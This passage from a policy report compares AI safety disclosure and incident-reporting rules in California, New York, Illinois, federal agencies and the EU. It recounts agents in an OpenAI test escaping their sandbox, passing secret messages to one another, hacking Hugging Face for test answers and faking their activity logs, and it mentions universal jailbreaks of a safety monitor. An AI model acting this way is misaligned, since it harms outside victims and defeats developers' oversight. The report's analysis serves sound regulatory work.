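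There is a good argument for letting companies write their own standards, since developers know their models better than legislators do and tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly. A score that seemed alarming when lawmakers wrote it into a statute might be ordinary a year later. But SB 53 makes every promise in a framework enforceable without requiring any particular promise. A company that commits to strict safeguards therefore takes on more legal risk than one that commits to very little, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

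### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's requirements are close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final amendment left the core transparency duties largely intact but defined large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power. The law also exempts academic research and charges large developers fees to fund oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

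New York's AI office can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it may be able to require fuller summaries if companies publish thin ones.

Illinois also requires a framework on ten subjects, but not until 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same yearly review, 30-day deadline for publishing changes, and summaries of risk assessments. The main difference is the annual audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, companies must give their auditors unredacted versions of what they publish, so someone outside the company will see the redacted passages.

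### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and other institutions have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, reported on their own models, and the researchers prepared reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

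Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, a marked fall from the year before. xAI and the image company Midjourney both scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history. According to the article, neither company shared any information about its training data, the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them. The researchers concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

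Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the team added indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. The index also gives credit for disclosures that SB 53 doesn't require, such as information about training data and environmental impact, so a company could fully obey the law and still score badly.

The index came out in December 2025 and assessed models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. These models all predate SB 53, so the index shows what companies disclosed voluntarily. The law should make the most difference to companies near the bottom of the index. If xAI has enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer, it must now publish some information about the risks to release a new frontier model.

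A good system card discloses far more than the law requires. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5 with a new coding model, covers three tests of hacking ability and explains the limitations of each. In the most realistic test, models try to break into simulated computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI also disclosed unfavorable results. Red-teamers working on an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests found six universal jailbreaks, methods of bypassing a safeguard that work on many different requests. OpenAI released the model anyway and gave its reasons, including that it would still monitor for misuse and could ban offenders.

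Readers can use this evidence to disagree with OpenAI's decision, but they can't check most of it. OpenAI designed the network test, chose the passing marks and wrote the card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which it withheld partly because the details could help attackers.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The same system card led to the first public dispute over whether a company had broken SB 53. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under its framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three tests, so OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution.

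The Midas Project claimed that the rating meant OpenAI had to keep another set of promises. According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It explained in the system card that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has high hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

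Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the framework was not ambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it kept its promise, because it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

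Even under OpenAI's reading, its position depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains mixed evidence on the model's autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, which had early access, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular reported that the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

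This evidence leaves real doubt about the model's autonomy, and OpenAI handled that doubt inconsistently. It added safeguards because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, but when it couldn't measure long-range autonomy well, it assumed the model lacked that ability and added no safeguards. The Midas Project had the better argument on this point, although that alone doesn't prove a violation.

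SB 53 does little to resolve a dispute like this. The good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its separate duty to comply with its framework, so an honest misreading might not be a defense. Yet the section doesn't explain how to interpret an unclear framework, and the company under suspicion wrote the framework itself. Whether the 30-day rule applied also depends on how the framework is read. If OpenAI's note was a material change, the company had until about March 7 to publish a new version with a justification, but there was no deadline if the note only explained what the framework had always meant.

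The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding on the complaint appears to have followed.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, much as the Midas Project had claimed in February. The attack shows that models can do damage outside a company while the company is still testing them, but it doesn't establish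 whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards, because it involved different models.

The Midas Project could make its February complaint only because OpenAI had published both a specific framework and a detailed system card to compare with it.

### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI is part of NIST, the agency that was supposed to write the testing guidance under the 2023 order. CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

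The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Without such versions, testers could not tell whether a model that refuses to write an exploit is able to write one. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

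CAISI's agreements with developers are better in one respect than the 2023 order, since section 4.2 gave officials companies' own test results but no access to the models. But the order was mandatory, while a developer without an agreement has no obligation to CAISI. The agency describes its work as "driving voluntary product improvements" and doesn't mention a power to delay a release.

The public learns little from these tests. NIST's announcement doesn't name the models or give any results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex briefly describes CAISI's findings, but the company could decide what to include. CAISI's experts had used the model to find previously unknown software bugs, which they planned to report to the people who could fix them.

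The government has also reviewed several later models. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Anthropic had less choice, because in June the administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Forlini gives no test results for these models.

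### The June 2026 order

Trump set up a more formal process on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". This designation doesn't depend on the 10^26 threshold in state law, so a model trained with less computing power can qualify if it is good enough at hacking, which would fix one of the problems with compute thresholds.

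The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those other partners, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The longer period would have given testers more time to find problems that appear only after long use.

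Trump included a clause to keep the process from becoming a licensing system. Under the clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so agencies keep their powers under other laws. It doesn't mention reporting duties, so it would not conflict with a future rule that required companies to disclose test results but not to get permission to release a model.

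The order's biggest weakness is that it covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The 2023 order covered both dangers. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, which cover national security more broadly.

The administration decided not to publish the framework. Companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, but the public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

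There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to do well or badly on them and hostile governments could learn what American officials worry about. Hiding which released models were tested is much harder to justify, because customers then can't tell a model that government experts examined for a month from one they never saw.

### What the same companies report in Europe

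Developers that sell their models in the European Union must give officials there considerably more. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and keep technical documentation, including test results, that the Commission's AI Office can request. The Commission can demand access to a model to run its own evaluation.

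A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, companies send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model, normally before the model goes on the European market. The report describes the model's capabilities, how the company tested it, the results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. As in California, companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, but the code requires every company to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

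Companies that follow the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can leave out sensitive details. The Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, except those who give their models away for research or personal use outside the market.

American officials have no right to see the full reports. The Act requires European officials to protect companies' confidential information, though the Commission can share it with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. SB 53's publication rules don't require companies to give California copies of what they file in Europe. A San Francisco developer can therefore send detailed test results to Brussels and publish only a summary at home.

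## Reporting incidents

An incident report describes what went wrong, whereas safety frameworks and transparency reports describe what a company expects from a model. After an event that the law defines, the developer sends the report to a government office by a deadline.

Incident reports are easy to confuse with other kinds of notice. An organization that suffers an intrusion sends a data-breach notice to people whose personal information the intruder may have taken. A near-miss report covers an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A public disclosure goes to everyone, and the company usually decides whether to make one and what to put in it.

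Suppose a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers, copies patient records and disables a machine, injuring a patient. The developer would have to report the incident to California because of the injury, and the hospital would have to notify its patients of the breach. If the developer had caught the same model trying to escape a week earlier and stopped it, that attempt would have been a near miss. California requires AI developers to report near misses only in one narrow case, and it never requires them to tell the public about an incident.

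### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
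- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

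These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the best model in the country, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report that either. The loss would be too small to count as a catastrophe, and the loss-of-control rule covers only death and injury. Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report even if it causes no harm.

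A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, the law would not require a company to call the police if it discovered that model weights had been stolen and feared that the thieves were about to use them in an attack.

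The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal that developers use, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page on the law. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. Public reports matter because the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does.

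Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office may have to keep these yearly reports vague to avoid identifying anyone.

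### The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. If a developer learned on March 1, 2027, that one of its models had injured someone, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due on March 4 and its report to California on March 16. Earlier notice gives officials a better chance to limit the damage, although a company may know very little about the cause after three days.

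The shorter deadline doesn't make more events reportable. All three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

New York originally planned to require reports on more kinds of incidents than California's SB 53 does. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, New York's bill, as it stood in September 2025, would have made an incident reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill listed examples such as a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and the loss of human control. A spokesman for the bill's author said reportable incidents could include events that had not yet led to harm. New York dropped this broader trigger when it adopted California's definition.

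### The Hugging Face break-in

The first major test of these definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, researchers turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet.

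OpenAI had some warning of the attack. It acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later investigated on terms OpenAI set. METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

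OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only within the test. They got out of the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. Once on the internet, they worked out that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems to look for them.

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Early accounts described a similar number within a few hours, but the later analysis showed that the campaign lasted several days.

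According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who was responsible. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, safeguards blocked the data, so they used a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. An earlier warning from OpenAI would have saved them some of that work, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify victims.

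Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had carried out the attack. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the public accounts don't give a date for those communications.

OpenAI told the public sooner than SB 53 would have required it to tell the state. Even if it had discovered the attack on the first day, July 9, a report would not have been due until July 24. But companies don't always volunteer such information so quickly. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local described that incident as previously undisclosed.

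By then, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins that it found while reviewing its own test logs, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. KQED warned in July that the remaining developers' silence didn't mean they had had no incidents. Arnold and Llerena add that disclosing an incident brings a company more scrutiny than staying silent, which gives other companies a reason not to search too thoroughly for their own.

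### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing on August 10. In CalMatters' rough transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow didn't answer directly. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold".

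Snow didn't explain which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. Earlier in the hearing, he had acknowledged that the state knew about the recent break-ins because companies had chosen to disclose them, not because the law required it.

His conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody has reported that the break-in injured anyone, so it can't count as a harmful theft of weights or a harmful loss of control. The known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI probably did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but that isn't enough under SB 53.

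One injury is enough to trigger the loss-of-control rule. Bauer-Kahan overstated this threshold when she told the hearing that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But she was right about the larger problem, that a model could carry out a very serious cyberattack without triggering the rule.

Several public summaries of SB 53 omit deception by an AI model, the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The Assembly's background paper describes the law as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED's summary is much the same.

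When Arnold and Llerena analyzed the deception rule in July, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen answers, but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR published some of the missing evidence in late August, when it reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer uses to watch its agents is close to a textbook case of using deception to subvert monitoring. Snow's testimony predates this finding.

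The law's exclusion for evaluations is a weak reason not to report. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also conclude that the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, since OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company. The exclusion makes sense for researchers who deliberately tempt a model to lie, because they would otherwise have to report every lie, but much less sense for an escape that surprised the people running the test.

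The best argument against a duty to report is that the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less harm than a disaster with mass casualties. Hugging Face also found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, although the agents worked much faster than people could.

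A reasonable reply is that SB 53 itself lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these agents did both. Snow called the recent break-ins the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models acting on their own to compromise uninvolved companies' live systems. Officials would very likely learn something new about the risk from the first cases of their kind.

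Snow's reading is therefore defensible, but the text doesn't require it, and METR's findings weakened it. OpenAI had not settled on its own reading. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told the hearing that he couldn't give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company finished its investigation. A developer has to classify an incident before it knows whether a report is due, and OpenAI had not done so 20 days after announcing the attack.

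The size of the models could also matter, because only incidents involving frontier models are reportable. The emergency office would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had used to train them. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that no company met the law's thresholds when SB 53 passed, but this is doubtful because xAI had already released Grok 4, which was probably above the compute threshold. Smaller models can cause incidents too. Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

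Even a full report under SB 53 would have told the state very little about the break-in. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the short form doesn't ask:

- How difficult was the sandbox to escape?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How long did OpenAI take to notice the breach and contain it?
- Had it seen similar behavior before?
- How soon did it warn the companies affected?

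Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar conduct in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but had not fixed the problem in time. If California had required near-miss reports within 15 days, and if the irregular activity in May had qualified, the state would have known about it by June 15, more than three weeks before the attack began.

### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. In the request, which Engadget quotes in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI said the law should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from bypassing a developer's own security controls.

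This would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in without requiring a minimum amount of damage. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, so legislators would also have to make companies report their findings to the state.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, warned that the change could protect OpenAI from competition. He argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that new requirements for staff, technology and internal reviews would weigh most heavily on smaller developers. OpenAI made the same point in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state rules. The concern is fair for continuous monitoring, which OpenAI says takes substantial engineering work and computing power. It is much less persuasive for incident reports, because a short form costs almost nothing to file.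 Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyberattack or security lapse at an AI developer. That limit is sensible, because the state doesn't need a report on AI safety when a criminal steals an OpenAI employee's password. But the Hugging Face break-in was different, as Snow himself explained to legislators. There was no human attacker, and the developer's own system chose the target. California could require reports of those cases and still leave out ordinary cybercrime.

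State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including those in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers wouldn't have had to establish that the model was deceptive, and the bill had no exclusion for evaluations. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in didn't demonstrably increase the risk of a much larger disaster.

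Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on how much an event could change what officials understand about the risks. Developers would report thefts of model weights and losses of control even if nobody was hurt, along with unexpected behavior that revealed advanced hacking or biological abilities. They argue that the requirement can cover many events because each report would include little information, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

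The plan also addresses the main practical objection, that paperwork could distract a company during an emergency. A developer would send a brief notice at first and a full account after containing the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Regulators would have the power to adjust the list of reportable events as they learned more, and to investigate when a company's account left important questions unanswered.

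Under a broad rule, officials could receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones, and companies might test less if they were legally required to report every strange result. To counter the incentive to test less, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum testing requirements and let companies combine and anonymize some reports. The volume of reports seems manageable while there are so few frontier developers, particularly if regulators can remove categories that prove uninformative.

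California has not yet amended SB 53. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported in September that the governor had told agencies to draft new safety rules and had revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release, announced the resulting recommendations, which include expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The release refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The emergency office's first yearly report could omit all of these incidents if the office applies Snow's August interpretation to each of them.

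*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), also concludes that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to rewrite the law, on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, summarizes its main changes in *RTFB* as tougher enforcement, outside evaluators working within the companies, and a compute threshold of 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. The lower threshold would extend the reporting rule to some smaller models. The bill also has sections on critical safety incidents, but they will have no effect unless the Legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it.

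### What compulsory crash reports make possible

Federal regulators already require companies to report some accidents involving one kind of AI, automated driving systems. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators, by standing order, to report certain crashes of vehicles with these systems. The agency used its existing power to investigate safety defects, so it didn't need a new law. Companies that fail to report can face civil penalties.

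The agency relaxed the order in June 2025 but kept a low threshold. Under the revision, a company has five days to report a crash involving a driverless car if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report lesser crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 in property damage, compared with a damage threshold of $1 billion in SB 53.

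The crash order also requires reports regardless of who was at fault or why the car behaved as it did. A company has to report a serious crash even if another driver ran a red light and hit its car. This makes the duty much easier to apply than SB 53's deception rule, because nobody has to interpret a machine's behavior before deciding whether to file, and investigators can work out the cause afterward.

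The agency publishes much of the data, so outsiders can look for patterns across companies. In a published analysis, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses its reported crashes to compare its cars' crash rate per mile with an estimated rate for people driving in the same areas. Waymo finds that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile.

The comparison also shows the limits of incident reports. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the federal data, but the order doesn't make companies report their total mileage, so the mileage used to calculate the crash rate comes from Waymo. If a company published no mileage, it could have few crashes because its cars were safe or because they hardly drove. The estimate for human drivers also has to be adjusted, because people don't report every minor crash to the police.

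To make it possible to calculate an incident rate, AI developers would need to publish an equivalent of mileage, such as the number of test runs or the hours that agents worked. Anthropic gave a rough version when it disclosed that it had found its three break-ins among about 141,000 test logs, or roughly two per 100,000. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the whole industry. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish such totals or to report most of the incidents.

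### Whether federal cyber rules fill the gap

Federal cybersecurity rules were written for a different problem, in which an outsider attacks a company's computers. They mostly require the victim to report the attack.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours. Companies do not have to report under the Act until CISA's final rule takes effect. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would have covered most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it could probably have applied to a large AI developer.

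But a company would report incidents it suffered itself. In a case like the one in July, Hugging Face would more clearly have to report, if it was large enough for the rule to cover it. OpenAI might also have to report what the agents did inside its research network, but only if the rule treated a company's own software as an intruder. Neither company would have to explain why the agents misbehaved or whether they might do it again.

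The Securities and Exchange Commission separately requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. This rule also concerns intrusions into a company's own systems. A developer whose agents attacked a much smaller company could decide that the attack wouldn't matter to the developer's shareholders, even if it revealed a serious safety problem.

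SB 53 already lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, as long as the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and is meant to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The cyber rules aren't meant for that, so developers couldn't use them to satisfy SB 53.

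## Company promises and independent audits

Developers have promised to do many things that no law requires. These promises are useful to outsiders only if someone would notice a company breaking them.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a dangerous virus, then skips the test on one model to meet a release date. If the promise was a voluntary commitment, nobody outside the company knows it was broken, and nobody can fine the company. If a law requires the company to keep the promise, the promise becomes an obligation, and the state can punish the company, but only if an official finds out about the missing test. In a verified obligation, an outside body regularly checks whether the company is complying and reports to someone who can act. A checker who asked for the test records of every model would see that one set was missing.

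California requires large AI developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks but has no regular process for checking that they do, so it relies on employees, journalists and groups such as the Midas Project to spot violations. Promises that a company leaves out of its framework are even harder to enforce.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, three months before signing the 2023 order, President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined later. All of the companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't safely do. The other commitments covered a way for outsiders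 to report flaws, labels for AI-made content, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on much the same subjects took effect. No such federal regulation has taken effect, so the promises arguably still stand by their own terms.

Sixteen companies from several countries made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level, a limit that SB 53 does not contain.

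Companies are still signing new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The signers commit to a "human-centred approach" to AI. A breach of that promise is much harder to identify than a missed deadline to publish a document.

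### How well companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

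A company that scored zero might have guarded its model weights well and said nothing about it. But two years after the promise, outsiders couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept it.

The main Seoul promise was easier to check because it set a deadline for publishing a specific document. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published safety frameworks. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but finished in about six.

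In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments. No court or agency could settle the dispute, because the commitments had no legal force.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and the grades depend partly on the experts' judgment of what makes a good plan, so the index is a weaker test than the White House study of whether companies kept specific promises.

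Companies have also weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good while others went ahead. That may well be true, but it means voluntary commitments are least reliable under heavy competition, when companies have the strongest reasons to reduce safety measures.

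### The four layers of the Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page Accord on September 29, 2026. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord.

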